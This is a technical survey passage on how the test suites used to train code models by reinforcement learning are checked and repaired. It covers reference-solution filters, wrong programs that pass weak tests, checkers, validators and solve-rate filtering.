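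The percentages in the first row are consistent with 18 correct programs passing each time, along with 155 wrong programs when only the small inputs were used, 13 when the regular inputs were added, and 12 with all three kinds. The revised paper gives slightly different percentages for this row (9.79%, 56% and 58.33%). A suite of ten small inputs has twice as many tests as DeepCoder requires, but about nine in ten of the programs that passed it were wrong.

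Adding the regular inputs also roughly tripled the number of tests, so the larger count could explain part of the improvement. It can't explain all of it, because many of these programs have correct logic but run slowly, and another twenty small inputs would not make them time out.

Large random inputs can still miss slow programs, as with the chain-shaped tree earlier, but targeted inputs can catch them. One AtCoder problem gives the heights of up to 100,000 squares in a row. You start on any square and keep moving right as long as the next square is no higher, and the task is to find the greatest possible number of moves. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B wrote a program that simulates the walk from every starting square. On random heights, most walks end after a step or two, so the program finishes quickly even with 100,000 squares. If the heights descend all the way, it needs about 5 billion steps and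 times out. The chance that ten random heights in a row descend is about 1 in 3.6 million, so even thousands of random lists would not catch the program. One of the targeted generators caught it by producing a descending list.

On the second-easiest Codeforces problems, targeted inputs raised precision by more than 50 points, while the regular inputs had raised it by about 6. The uneven sampling of Codeforces programs is unlikely to explain a difference this large. In the AtCoder rows, targeted inputs added little. The most important kind of input therefore depends on the problem, and the number of tests doesn't show whether a suite includes it.

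For problems without a reference solution, He and colleagues tried a version of their pipeline that produces 11 tests: ten edge cases and one input at the maximum size the problem allows. On 165 AtCoder problems with 50 programs each, its false positive rate was 17.67%, compared with 32.49% for *ACECODER*'s method, which starts with 20 tests per problem. The false negative rates were similar, at 2.19% and 2.59%.

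One AtCoder problem explains much of the gap. A cafeteria sells up to 100,000 main dishes and 100,000 side dishes, some pairs are unavailable, and the program must find the most expensive meal. *ACECODER*'s method left 16 tests for this problem, enough to meet even *Klear-Reasoner*'s threshold. None of the tests has more than five main dishes or five side dishes, so a program that tries every pair passes them all. At full size, it would have to check 10 billion pairs. The model had to write each test's output as well as its input, which favors small cases, and the filter is more likely to remove longer tests because they are more likely to contain mistakes.

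Good suites can also have many more tests than they need. On 500 AtCoder problems, He and colleagues deleted 60% of the official tests at random, and precision fell by only 0.63%. The same cut to their own suites, which average 39 tests, lowered precision by 5.94%. Requiring a minimum number of tests would reject some problems with reduced official suites, even though those suites still worked almost as well as the full ones.

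*Klear-CodeTest* (2025) compared reinforcement learning using 16 of the original public tests per problem with reinforcement learning using 16 newly generated ones. The run with the new tests showed more sustained improvement on medium and hard problems. The two runs also used different sandboxes and separately selected sets of 3,000 training problems, so the tests may not explain the whole difference.

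Requiring a minimum number of tests guarantees little. If the minimum is higher than the number of examples in the problem statement, and the tests are all different, a program that merely memorizes the examples will fail. However high the minimum is, any number of other wrong programs may pass because the suite lacks the inputs on which they fail. A threshold of around five is still worth applying because it has almost no downside, but raising it to 16 or 20 discards more problems without ensuring that the rest have tests with large or unusual inputs.

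Later work has kept fixed test counts but chosen the tests more carefully. *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping* (2026) deletes tests that known faulty programs pass, then selects 40 varied tests from the rest. In its worked example, 248 tests remained after the deletions, but several of those selected were invalid because the program that checked the inputs didn't verify that a valid set of integer side lengths existed. One of these tests rejected correct answers from Qwen3-32B. To limit the damage from such tests, the training uses a stepwise reward instead of DeepCoder's all-or-nothing rule.

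## Removing problems whose tests reject correct programs

Projects usually look for wrong expected outputs by running a reference solution on the stored tests, since counting the tests wouldn't reveal them. If the solution fails, the tests, the grader or the solution itself may be wrong. Most projects drop the problem without finding out which.

This check is very good at catching wrong expected outputs, but it doesn't detect weak tests and misses many problems with more than one valid answer.

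### Running the reference solution on every test

For Skywork-OR1, He, Liu and colleagues applied the check in three steps:

1. Discard any problem whose test suite is empty, incomplete or corrupted.
2. Run the solution that came with the problem on every test.
3. Keep the problem only if the solution passes all of them.

The first step mostly checks whether software can read the data. For example, the script by the Chinese Information Processing Laboratory, ISCAS, tries to read the stored tests as a Python data structure, then as JSON (a common text format for data), and rejects the problem if both attempts fail. It does not carry out the second step, because it never runs the reference solution.

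The second step gives a strong guarantee when every input is valid and has exactly one correct output, and the reference solution is correct. If the solution then passes every test, every expected output must be right, however many tests there are.

Dropping a whole problem when the solution fails one test favors problems with few tests, because larger suites are more likely to contain a mistake. *ACECODER*'s filter avoids this bias by deleting only the tests that the solution fails, which makes sense if the solution is more trustworthy than the tests.

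For DeepCoder, Luo and colleagues ran an external, official solution to every problem in the dataset and kept a problem only if its solution passed all the tests. The script for this check is in the folder of tests for the project's reward code, so it presumably used the same grader as training. Training ran at most 15 tests per program, so the check was stricter than necessary. It could remove a problem because of a mistake in a short test that training would never use.

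In *Code-R1*, Liu and Zhang (2025) considered the tests for their 2,000 LeetCode problems generally reliable and concentrated on TACO, where about 10,000 of 26,000 problems passed local validation. They list three sources of noise in such datasets: wrong tests, unsolvable prompts (such as those with missing images), and differences between the environment that runs the code and the one it was written for.

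A reference solution can expose the first and third of these. It can't expose an unsolvable prompt, because running the program doesn't involve the problem statement. In AceReason-Nemotron, Chen and colleagues addressed this separately by removing problems where images made the statement unclear. They also removed problems with incorrect tests and problems with no reference solution.

Open-R1's Python problem set, `verifiable-coding-problems-python`, follows a format that Hugging Face's *Open R1* documentation credits to Prime Intellect. Each problem must list a programming language and a set of tests, each with an input, an output and a type. The required format has no field for a reference solution, so a dataset can meet it even if nobody has run a correct program on the tests. Swift's *Code Training with GRPO*, a guide for another training toolkit, loads a 10,000-problem version of the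 set in its training command.

Wrong tests lower a correct program's reward less under Open-R1's grader than under DeepCoder's, because Open-R1's reward is the fraction of tests passed. If one test in a hundred is wrong, a correct program loses 0.01 under Open-R1 but the entire reward under DeepCoder. If all the correct programs lose the same 0.01, their advantages over clearly wrong programs barely change.

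But GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which can magnify a tiny difference. Suppose seven correct programs score 0.99, and an eighth scores 1.00 because a bug makes it produce the incorrect output that the wrong test expects. The eighth gets an advantage of +2.65 and the correct programs get −0.38 each, the same as if the rewards had been 1 and 0. This should be rare, since the eighth program also has to pass the other 99 tests.

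### What a passing reference solution can hide

| Fault | Reference solution | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong expected output, correct reference solution | Fails | The project removes a bad problem |
| Tests too few or too easy | Passes | Wrong programs earn rewards |
| Bug in the reference solution, correct tests | Usually fails | The project loses a good problem |
| Bug in the reference solution that produced the expected outputs | Passes | Correct programs get 0 |
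| Invalid input, with an expected output from the reference solution | Passes | Other correct programs may get 0 |

The second row is the main limitation. A correct program passes a weak suite as easily as a strong one, so running correct programs can't show how many wrong ones would pass. *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs* (2026) treats soundness for the reference solution and the ability to expose plausible wrong programs as separate requirements, and the check covers only the first.

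The official solutions in DeepCoder's data had passed every test, but Chen and colleagues found wrong programs that also passed all the selected tests and then failed the official ones. For the March 2025 update on *Open R1* (2025), Hugging Face took programs that DeepSeek-R1 had written for seven Codeforces problems and submitted them to Codeforces. The programs had passed all the public tests, but all seven failed. Seven problems are too few to estimate an error rate, but nothing suggests that a correct program would have failed the public tests on any of them.

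Later work on software repair, where a model has to fix a bug in an existing code repository, also checks the tests against a wrong program. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) requires the tests to fail on the repository with the bug and pass on the repaired version. If they don't, an AI agent revises them and tries again. This catches tests that pass whether or not the bug is fixed, though tests that pass this check may still accept a bad fix that nobody tried. Contest problems don't come with a broken program, so a project has to get its wrong programs from somewhere else.

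The check also depends on the reference solution being correct. Suppose the earlier list problem, which asks for the largest number minus the smallest, has a reference solution that initializes the largest number to 0. Given −5 and −2, it prints 5 instead of 3. If the same program produced the expected outputs, the suite will contain the wrong answer 5, and the reference solution will pass because the check only compares its output with its own earlier output.

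The reliability of a reference solution depends on its source. HardTests, by He, Choi and colleagues, gives a high reliability rating to programs accepted by AtCoder and to the solutions in CodeContests. "Verified" programs from TACO get a medium rating because they were verified by passing TACO's own tests, which let some wrong programs through. Programs that fail those tests get a low rating but aren't dismissed entirely, because the tests also reject some correct programs.

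Using TACO's verified programs to check TACO's tests is therefore circular. Nous Research lists TACO Verified among the sources of DeepCoder's problems. If its solutions were verified by passing TACO's tests, DeepCoder's check of those problems did little more than confirm that its own grader gave the same results.

Even highly rated solutions can have bugs. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* reports the results of running new tests on programs that CodeContests labels correct. On one problem, the share that passed dropped by 7.33 percentage points, and manual inspection showed that the new test was valid and the failing programs had real bugs. On another, the share dropped from 100% to 80.52%, while the false positive rate fell from 20.28% to 3.00%. The paper attributes these changes to subtleties in a hard problem that the original tests didn't cover. A reference solution picked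 at random for that problem would have had about a one in five chance of failing the new tests.

In other cases the new tests were at fault. Some had such heavy inputs that most correct programs timed out, and others broke the rules in the problem statement. A failed check doesn't show whether the test or the solution is wrong, so someone has to look at the test.

Comparing several solutions reduces the risk of incorrect tests. He, Choi and colleagues ran up to eight human-written programs per problem, starting with those from the more reliable sources. If two gave equivalent outputs on more than 90% of the inputs, the team accepted the agreed outputs as correct. A bug then gets into the tests only if two programs share it. This is much less likely, but programmers do make the same mistakes, especially on edge cases. Two programs that differ only on edge cases can also still meet the 90%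 threshold, and filtering out the inputs they disagree on would remove some of the most useful tests.

### Problems with several valid answers

The example test in Hugging Face's documentation comes from a Codeforces problem that has several valid answers. Given a set of distinct binary words, a program must find the fewest words to reverse so that the words can be put in an order where each one starts with the digit that ended the previous one. No two words may be the same after the reversals. The program must print the number of reversals, followed by the positions of the words to reverse.

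The first case in the test has four words: 0001, 1000, 0011 and 0111. Three start with 0 and end with 1, and only one starts with 1 and ends with 0, so no order works without a reversal. Reversing the first word would duplicate 1000, but reversing either the third or the fourth works. The stored output is a single reversal, of the third word, so a correct program that reverses the fourth instead fails an exact comparison.

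The last case has the words 01, 001, 0001 and 00001. It needs two reversals, and any two of the words will work, so there are six correct choices. The stored output lists positions 1 and 2. With the two choices in the first case, the whole test has 12 correct outputs even if programs always print the positions in increasing order, and exact comparison accepts only one of them.

A reference solution that searches from left to right for words to reverse will choose the stored positions and pass. The problem then stays in the dataset, and a correct program that searches from right to left gets no credit for this test. Training would favor left-to-right search, although the problem statement allows both directions.

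An early version of Open-R1's grader could be too lenient on the same test because it compared the program's output with the expected output line by line and stopped at the end of the shorter one. A program that printed only "1" would match the first line and pass, with most of the test unanswered. The code appears in Tizkova, *How Hugging Face Is Using E2B to Replicate DeepSeek-R1*, a case study from the company that supplied the sandbox. According to a comment in the code, a proper validator is still to come.

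Chen and colleagues removed every problem that needed a checker, along with interactive problems and those that depend on a site's own code template. This avoids rejecting correct programs on those problems, but it can shrink a dataset considerably. HardTests, by He, Choi and colleagues, reports that 25.4% of its problems, or about 6,800 of 26,600, need a special function to judge outputs. The figure is approximate because GPT-4o made that decision for each problem. Removal also changes the mix of problems, because tasks that ask a program to construct something, such as a graph or a sequence of moves, are more likely to have several correct answers.

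He, Liu and colleagues describe multiple valid outputs as common in real-world testing, but their sandbox can't grade problems that allow them, and they list no separate filter for these problems. The reference-solution check would have removed such a problem if its solution printed a different valid answer from the stored one, and kept it if the two happened to match.

The alternative is to write a checker. The instructions that He, Choi and colleagues gave GPT-4o include three examples:

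- If the answer is a list in any order, the checker sorts both lists before comparing them.
- If the task is to choose directions for the edges of a graph so that it has no cycles, the checker uses the stored output only to see whether a solution exists. It then examines the program's own graph.
- If the task is to find two numbers in a given range, one of which divides the other, the checker does the division and ignores the stored output.

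Checkers can also have bugs. In the graph example, the instructions mention checking that every printed edge exists in the input and that the edges form no cycles. A checker that did only this would accept a program that printed "YES" and a single edge from the input. Still, the tests and any checker together cost an average of $0.23 per problem, so discarding a quarter of a dataset to avoid writing checkers is hard to justify now. For problems from the International Olympiad in Informatics, Hugging Face could release the contest's checkers along with the tests.

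Tasks for coding agents have a similar weakness. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) describes tests that require the exact wording of a message from the original developers' fix, even when the task description never mentions that wording. The original fix passes, so the reference-solution check doesn't detect the problem, but an equally good fix with a different message gets a reward of 0. According to the paper, such a test is fair for catching later regressions but gives a wrong label for training. The paper traces each of these rejections to a single assertion (one condition within a test), so a project could delete that assertion and keep the task.

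### Correct programs that fail because of the grader

A correct program can fail correct tests if it runs in the wrong environment, and a project that filters on those failures will remove good problems. The CodeContests solutions include programs in both Python 2 and Python 3. Many Python 2 programs won't start under Python 3, and others start but behave differently. For example, `print(7/2)` prints 3 in Python 2 and 3.5 in Python 3. Some AtCoder programs also need AtCoder's own library.

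Time limits can also reject correct programs. Open-R1's early grader allowed 5 seconds per test, compared with 6 to 12 for DeepCoder and 15 for NousCoder-14B. A correct Python program that takes 10 seconds on a test would fail under Open-R1's limit and pass under NousCoder-14B's. If a project checks its problems with a longer limit than it uses in training, it can keep problems whose reference solutions would get no reward.

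In the code that Tizkova reproduces, a timeout also stops the scoring function before it returns a score. A program that passes nine tests and times out on the tenth therefore loses its partial credit. If an error reaches the outer function, every program in that call gets 0, which mostly wastes computing time. An error that affects only some of the correct programs does more harm, because the model then learns to avoid them.

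Such errors are most likely when many programs run at once. He, Liu and colleagues first combined asynchronous testing with process pools (groups of reusable worker processes), but later found that the sandbox could crash and return incorrect results, so they switched to multiprocessing alone. The PRIME sandbox occasionally failed correct programs, but they gave no error rate for it. Their own sandbox's 50 GB memory limit should almost never cause a correct program to fail, because contest problems rarely allow close to that much memory.

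Liu and Zhang had trouble with timeouts under heavy load and with programs that exceeded operating-system limits. They call the resulting errors "false positives", but the usual term is false negatives. They tried remote servers, paid services and Docker, which runs each program in a separate container. Docker was generally reliable but ran only about 20 programs per second on 192 processor cores, so they settled on firejail, a lighter Linux tool for restricting what a program can do. Thinking Machines' *Replicating DeepCoder with Tinker*, a later recipe for training on the same kind of problems, however, uses a Docker-based sandbox by default.

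Even a low rate of random errors adds up over a long test suite. If each run of a test has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false timeout, a correct program will fail a 50-test suite 4.9% of the time. In a group of eight correct programs, at least one will fail 33% of the time.

The same errors would make the reference-solution check remove 4.9% of good 50-test problems. Rerunning the failures once would reduce this to about 0.2%, if the errors are independent. But retrying during the check won't reduce these errors during training unless the training grader retries too.

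A reference solution that passes on an idle machine may time out when hundreds of programs are running. Liu and Zhang recommend testing the data and the sandbox together for every new dataset and environment before training starts. To catch failures under load, that test should use the same language versions, time limits and number of parallel workers as the training run.

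## Finding and replacing tests that wrong programs can pass

Dataset developers can check whether a test suite is too weak by running it on programs known to be wrong. If one of them passes every test, the suite is missing an input that would expose the error. The developers can then drop the problem or add better tests.

For AceReason-Nemotron, Chen and colleagues dropped problems with weak tests. Several other teams have added tests instead, because the problems with the weakest tests tend to be the hardest, and those are the ones a strong model can still learn from. Language models write most of the added tests, and some of those tests are also wrong.

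### Running programs known to be wrong

In the earlier example problem, a program must output the largest number in a list minus the smallest, or 0 if the list is empty. Lists can have up to 200,000 numbers. Suppose the stored suite has six tests, each a list of two to fifty numbers with at least one positive number. The table shows two pools of ten submissions that the contest site rejected.

| Mistake | Pool A | Pool B | Do the stored tests catch it? |
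| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Crashes on an empty list | 3 | 0 | No |
| Compares every pair of numbers, which takes too long | 2 | 0 | No |
| Starts the maximum at 0, which is wrong if all numbers are negative | 1 | 0 | No |
| Subtracts the first number instead of the smallest | 2 | 6 | Yes |
| Ignores the last number | 2 | 4 | Yes |

Six of the ten programs in pool A pass the test suite, so the project drops the problem. A project using pool B keeps the problem because none of that pool's programs pass the same suite.

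Three more tests would catch every program in pool A: an empty list, a list of negative numbers and a list of 200,000 numbers. A wrong program outside the pool might still pass, such as one that stores the result in a 32-bit integer, which overflows if the numbers range from −2 billion to 2 billion.

A bigger pool of wrong programs makes the check stricter. If a test suite misses 5% of the wrong programs that people submit, it has a 60% chance (0.95^10) of catching all of ten chosen at random, and the project will then keep the problem. With a hundred, the chance falls to 0.6%.

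But a bigger pool is also more likely to contain a mislabeled program. Suppose 1% of the "wrong" programs are really correct, and the site rejected them because of an old compiler or a slow machine. In a pool of 100, there is then about a 63% chance that at least one program would pass a perfect suite. A project that drops a problem whenever any program passes would lose that problem even though its tests are good.

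*CodeContests+* instead sets thresholds for its high-quality subset, which keeps a problem if its test suite accepts at least 90% of the correct submissions and rejects at least 90% of the wrong ones. The dataset also lists both rates for every problem, so users can set their own thresholds. The 90% thresholds are lenient for a weak model, though, because a suite that just meets them has the same error rates as the one in the earlier calculation, where 68% of a weak model's passing programs were wrong.

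The pool should also resemble the programs that the tests will grade. Rejected human submissions are easy to collect, but models write slow programs more often than people do. A pool of model-written programs would match better, but each one needs an official verdict. A project that can run the official tests to get those verdicts could train on them instead. The check is therefore most useful for sites like Codeforces, which publish verdicts but not complete tests.

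### AceReason-Nemotron's filter and DeepCoder's tests

To lower the risk of weak tests, Chen and colleagues collected problems from sites with strong public tests instead of using datasets like TACO and APPS. They then picked tests that covered tricky edge cases and inputs at the size limits, and removed problems if incorrect solutions passed their tests.

Chen and colleagues say their tests eliminate false positives, but this kind of check can't establish that because it covers only the wrong programs they ran. They don't say which programs these were, how many they ran per problem, or how many problems the rule removed. They had DeepSeek-R1 write eight programs for each problem to measure its difficulty and could have used the failed ones for this check, but they don't say whether they did. Other teams therefore can't reproduce the filter or tell how strict it was.

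They also criticized DeepCoder's training set, which Together AI had described as verifiable, because some wrong programs pass its selected tests. They didn't say how often this happens or how many problems it affects, and they gave no example. Almost any large dataset has at least one test suite that a wrong program can pass, so the finding alone doesn't show that DeepCoder's tests are worse than those in other datasets.

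The weakness is still probably common among DeepCoder's harder problems, because many come from TACO, whose tests have low precision on hard problems. The remedy depends on what "selected" means here. If the wrong programs passed the 15 or fewer tests that DeepCoder's grader runs but would have failed another stored test, running all the stored tests would solve the problem. If they passed every stored test, the project needs new tests.

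### Completing the Codeforces suites

Open-R1's Codeforces dataset, which has more than 10,000 problems, is an attempt to supply those new tests for one site. Codeforces cuts off long tests, so Hugging Face stored only the official tests shown in full and a flag for whether any are missing.

Two problems from a 2017 contest show how much the number of missing tests depends on the input format. The input for "Product transformation" is four integers, so all 18 official tests are short and the dataset includes them all. The input for "Exploration plan" describes a country with up to 600 cities and 20,000 roads. Of its 44 official tests, the dataset is missing those with large maps, which are the most likely to catch a slow program.

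Hugging Face generated extra tests for problems with missing ones:

1. DeepSeek-R1 wrote programs that generate edge cases and inputs at the size limits.
2. An accepted human solution produced the expected outputs.
3. Several other accepted solutions ran on the same inputs, and the team deleted any test on which they disagreed.
4. Where possible, the team ran wrong submissions that had passed several of the public tests, or even all of them. It ranked a test as harder if more of these programs failed it, and also if its input was larger.
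5. It kept the hardest tests and a random sample of easier ones, so that a model could earn partial rewards as it improved.

The fourth step uses wrong programs to choose tests, not to decide which problems to drop. Wrong programs that pass the public tests work well for this because their mistakes are ones the public tests miss. But the step only ranks tests relative to each other, so if every wrong program passes every generated test, the largest inputs still rank highest and the problem stays in the dataset.

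"Exploration plan" has no generated tests, so it isn't in the subset that Hugging Face calls verifiable. A problem in that subset must have either a complete set of official tests or some generated ones, and at least three human solutions must have passed its available official tests. Hugging Face could easily apply the last condition because it had collected three correct solutions per problem from the site.

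About 30% of the problems need a checker. The team found these problems by looking for accepted solutions whose output differed from the stored output. DeepSeek-R1 then wrote 20 to 100 checkers for each problem, and the team tried them until one accepted the outputs of the correct human solutions.

A checker that accepts everything would also meet that condition. In "Digits", another problem from the same contest, a program must reduce a number of up to 200,000 digits to a single digit in three steps. In each step it may put plus signs between digits and add up the result. Many answers are valid, so a checker has to confirm that each line of output follows from the one before. A checker that tested only whether there are three lines and whether the last one adds up to a single digit would accept every correct solution, but also a program that prints 1 three times for any input. Trying up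 to 100 checkers raises the chance of picking one like this. Running wrong submissions through each checker would expose the problem, but Hugging Face's description of the method mentions only correct submissions.

### Inputs aimed at likely mistakes

To create the targeted inputs in HardTestGen, He and colleagues have GPT-4o predict how programs will go wrong. The instructions include a problem in which a program must keep deleting pairs of identical neighbors from a string of up to 100,000 characters until none are left. A fast solution reads the string once, while a slow one scans it repeatedly, deleting the pairs it finds on each pass.

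A random string has few pairs of adjacent equal letters, so a slow program that deletes these pairs in repeated passes still finishes quickly. A string made entirely of pairs, such as "aabbcc", has many more, but the program can delete them all in one pass. A string whose second half mirrors its first, such as "abccba", makes the program slow because each deletion creates only one new pair in the middle. A string of this kind with 100,000 characters takes about 50,000 passes.

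The system behind *CodeContests+* similarly uses one AI agent to read the problem, list its constraints and anticipate likely mistakes. The agent then writes a generator program and about 20 commands that make the generator produce inputs of different sizes and structures. The same command always gives the same input, and adding a meaningless label to the command gives a new random one. Wang and colleagues used this system to release five versions of the dataset, averaging 25 to 98 tests per problem.

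The smallest version has a quarter as many tests as CodeContests, but over 80% more problems that meet both 90% thresholds. The largest has almost twice as many qualifying problems as CodeContests. Most of the improvement therefore came from better tests and checkers, and quadrupling the number of tests added comparatively little.

Both systems have to guess what mistakes programs will make. Ruan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *EvolveCoder*, started from actual programs instead. They took problems from TACO, APPS, CodeContests and two other collections, and had GPT-4.1 mini rewrite each one as a harder problem with about 20 tests. Eight open models then wrote eight programs each, for a total of 64 per problem. Each round of improvement used two methods:

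- The first removes tests that nearly all the programs pass. It then shows a model the two programs with the highest scores and three whose results differ most from each other, and asks for tests that expose their remaining bugs.
- The second shows the model five programs that pass and fail nearly the same tests, and asks for tests that tell them apart. At least one of the five must pass each new test, and at least one must fail it.

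The second method produced more tests that survived the later filtering. After three rounds, the average suite had grown from about 11 tests to 35, and the chance that one of the 64 programs passed its whole suite had fallen from 43.80% to 31.22%.

Ruan and colleagues acknowledge that this fall doesn't by itself show that the tests improved. Wrong tests also lower the pass rate. Suppose 1% of the added tests had wrong expected outputs. With 24 more tests per problem, this would cut the pass rate from 43.8% to about 34%, even if the new tests caught no wrong programs.

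### Keeping invalid inputs out

A generator can produce inputs that violate the problem's constraints. HardTestGen therefore has GPT-4o write a validator for each problem, as CodeContests+ does with its own model. He and colleagues tell the model to pay particular attention to the phrase "It's guaranteed that", because what follows it is a condition the validator must check.

One of their published examples, the earlier problem about turning *n* into *m* by multiplying by 2 or 3, shows why this is necessary. Neither number may exceed 500 million. To make solvable inputs, GPT-4o's generator picks an *n* of up to 100 million and multiplies it by 2 or 3 up to 20 times, stopping when the result passes the limit. But it doesn't undo the last multiplication, so about 88% of its inputs have an *m* that is too large.

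Such an input can make a correct program fail. A program that tries every sequence of multiplications until it passes *m* never exceeds 1.5 billion on valid inputs, so it can safely use 32-bit integers, which go up to about 2.1 billion. If *m* is close to 1.5 billion, the same program can reach 4.5 billion and overflow.

A validator that checks the limit on *m* would remove these inputs. However, HardTestGen runs this generator ten times, and there is about a 28% chance that all ten inputs are invalid. The suite would then have few or no large solvable inputs, although it would keep the small ones that GPT-4o wrote directly.

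When an input fails validation in CodeContests+, the agent that wrote the generator receives the reason and, if possible, the line number. It then revises the generator until its inputs pass. This should leave fewer gaps in the tests than deleting invalid inputs. The system also tests each validator on the sample inputs in the problem statement. If the validator rejects a sample, the validator must be wrong, and a second agent corrects it.

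Sample inputs satisfy every constraint, so they can't reveal one that the validator leaves out. Wang and colleagues have no automatic way to find these omissions and say that a small number of invalid tests remain. *CodeContests+* reports that 100% of its tests are valid, meaning that they all passed its own validators.

HardTestGen's instructions allow a constraint to be left out of the validator, and left to the generator to satisfy, if checking it would take too long or make the code too complex. The model sees the validator when it writes the generators. This helps it follow the constraints, but a constraint missing from the validator may then be missing from the generators too.

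Human problem setters make the same kinds of mistakes. Wang and colleagues cite a wrong test in Problem J of the 2007 world finals of the ICPC, a university programming contest.

### Finding the right outputs

HardTestGen repairs some problems but drops many others, partly because it needs two human-written solutions that agree on most of the outputs. He et al. ran it on about 32,500 problems and got usable test suites for 81.9%. It failed on 6.62% because all the supposedly correct solutions were wrong, on 5.85% because the agreement rule eliminated every output, and on 3.72% because the model produced no valid inputs.

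EvolveCoder's rewritten problems are new, so they have no human solutions. The model writes the expected outputs, and Ruan and colleagues use the 64 programs to look for mistakes. They delete any test that fewer than 10% of the programs pass, because they consider it probably wrong. They also drop problems that have fewer than five tests left or that more than 60 of the 64 programs solve.

The 10% rule can delete good tests for hard problems. If only five of the 64 programs are correct, a test that catches all 59 wrong ones has a pass rate of 7.8%, so the rule removes it. Several narrower tests might together catch all 59, but the rule keeps each one only if at least two wrong programs pass it.

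The rule can also keep wrong tests. A test with a wrong expected output stays if seven programs make the same mistake. Each model contributes eight programs, so a mistake that one model makes repeatedly could be enough. Every correct program then fails the suite, but the problem could remain in the dataset because none of the rules removes problems that no program solves. Ruan and colleagues say they can't guarantee that the tests are correct, and cite stable training and better benchmark scores as evidence of the tests' quality.

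*ACE* (2026), a later system in which one model writes both programs and test inputs, also works without known correct outputs. It removes a test only if every candidate program fails it, because such tests mostly turned out to have invalid inputs. This rule is safer for hard problems if at least one candidate is correct, but a bad test stays in the dataset if even one program happens to pass it.

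### Gains in accuracy and training

He et al. compared their tests with those in TACO and CodeContests on the 1,253 problems described earlier and on human submissions to 800 Codeforces problems. Each cell gives average precision, then average recall, in percent.

| Programs from | TACO | CodeContests | HardTests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 61.0 / 79.0 | 51.6 / 86.0 | 79.2 / 91.7 |
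| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 70.2 / 78.9 | 61.8 / 89.6 | 81.5 / 95.4 |
| GPT-4o | 87.8 / 75.4 | 84.7 / 89.0 | 93.2 / 96.5 |
| Human contestants | 81.5 / 80.8 | 77.9 / 86.3 | 79.1 / 93.0 |

For the 7B model, precision improves the most over TACO, so far fewer rewards would go to wrong programs. For GPT-4o, recall improves by 21 points and precision by about 5. A strong model therefore benefits mainly because the new tests and checkers stop rejecting its correct programs. Looking only for wrong programs that pass would miss most of that benefit.

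The results also depend on the model that writes the tests. On the hardest of 500 AtCoder problems, replacing GPT-4o with Claude 4 Sonnet raised precision from 84.18% to 93.21% but lowered recall from 98.03% to 96.86%. Newer models would probably do even better.

Wang and colleagues examined whether better tests lead to a better model. They trained a 32-billion-parameter model on CodeContests problems with the original tests, and then with the CodeContests+ tests. The table gives the average percentage scores on recent LiveCodeBench problems.

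| LiveCodeBench problems | CodeContests tests | CodeContests+ tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 95.8 | 96.5 |
| Medium | 78.6 | 81.2 |
| Hard | 32.9 | 34.0 |

The gains are small but consistent. However, the comparison favors the new tests because Wang and colleagues used the high-quality subset, which contains only problems where the CodeContests+ tests met both 90% thresholds. A fairer comparison would also include problems where the new tests did badly.

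Ruan and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B separately on the dataset from each round of EvolveCoder. Its average benchmark score was 44.8 before this training, 46.6 after training on the rewritten problems with their first tests, and 47.2, 48.5 and 49.0 after training with the three successive rounds of new tests. A little over half of the 4.2-point gain therefore came in those three later rounds. Some of that later gain may be due to the number of problems, which also grew, from 18,803 to 21,642. Still, wrong tests probably did not cause most of the fall in the pass rate, since scores kept rising as the tests became stricter.

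### Correct programs that the new tests reject

Large inputs catch slow programs, but they also raise the risk of rejecting correct ones. Results from He et al. show that adding their larger and targeted tests lowers recall by more than 1% on the hardest problems, although they say it never does. For the 14B model, recall fell from 98.59% with the small tests alone to 93.93% with the full suite.

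One example is the Codeforces problem "Fools and Roads", which has up to 100,000 cities connected as a tree and up to 100,000 pairs of cities to process. On this problem, He and colleagues compared tests from their method, HardTestGen, with tests from SymPrompt, which asks a model for inputs that exercise each path through a program's code. SymPrompt's largest input had eight cities, and its tests accepted all three slow programs and the one correct program. HardTestGen's tests rejected the three slow programs but also the correct one, because it ran out of time.

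On 163 programs written by GPT-4o, HardTestGen had a precision of 95.77% and a recall of 90.67%, compared with 62.28% and 94.67% for SymPrompt. For training, the much higher precision is worth the slightly lower recall. To recover some of that recall, He and colleagues suggest using slightly smaller inputs or processors more like the contest site's. A project could also time several accepted solutions on its own machines and set the time limit above the slowest, though too loose a limit would let slow programs through again.

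Another weakness of all the repaired datasets is that their tests stay fixed during training. Late in training, the model may make mistakes that were rare in the programs used to design the tests. *Code-A1* (2026) addresses this by training two models together, one that writes programs and one that writes tests. The test writer sees the current program and earns a higher reward when its tests make the program fail. Using separate models avoids the risk that one model doing both jobs would see its own code and choose tests that the code will pass. But a test with a wrong expected output also makes a program fail, so the test writer's reward is only useful with a separate check that its tests are correct.

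## What solve-rate filters catch and miss

Many projects also filter problems by how often a model solves them. They sample several programs per problem, run the tests and compute the solve rate, which is the fraction of programs that pass every test. They then drop problems with a solve rate of 0%, and often those at 100%.

A solve-rate filter mainly saves computing time, but it also removes some broken problems, such as those with a test that no correct program can pass. It is much worse at finding weak tests. Among hard problems, it drops those with sound tests more often than those with weak tests, because wrong programs that pass weak tests make a problem look easier than it is.

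### How projects apply the filter

When all the rollouts on a problem pass or all of them fail, GRPO's advantages are zero, and the time spent writing and testing those programs is wasted. Such groups can also make training less stable, according to He et al. The training objective for Skywork-OR1 includes a separate term that keeps the model's output varied. This term still applies to groups with zero advantage, so it gains relative weight when a batch has many of them.

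For each coding problem, one team sampled eight programs from the model it was about to train, and dropped the problem if none or all of them passed. It did this separately for its 7B and 32B models. At the start of each later training stage, the team also dropped problems that the model had solved every time in the previous stage.

For AceReason-Nemotron, Chen and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 attempt each problem eight times. They used the number of failed attempts as a difficulty score from 0 to 8 and excluded problems with a score of 8. Problems that R1 always solved could stay, because the 7B and 14B models being trained were far smaller and may still fail them. The first stage of training used scores up to 5 for the 7B model and up to 7 for the 14B model. The second stage started with all the problems and dropped the easier ones after each pass through the data.

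According to the model card for *DeepCoder-14B-Preview*, Agentica filtered "a subset of coding problems" by difficulty before training, but the card doesn't give the cutoffs or the number of rollouts. Agentica preferred this to the method in DAPO, a variant of GRPO that discards all-pass and all-fail groups during training, because DAPO's extra sampling slows training.

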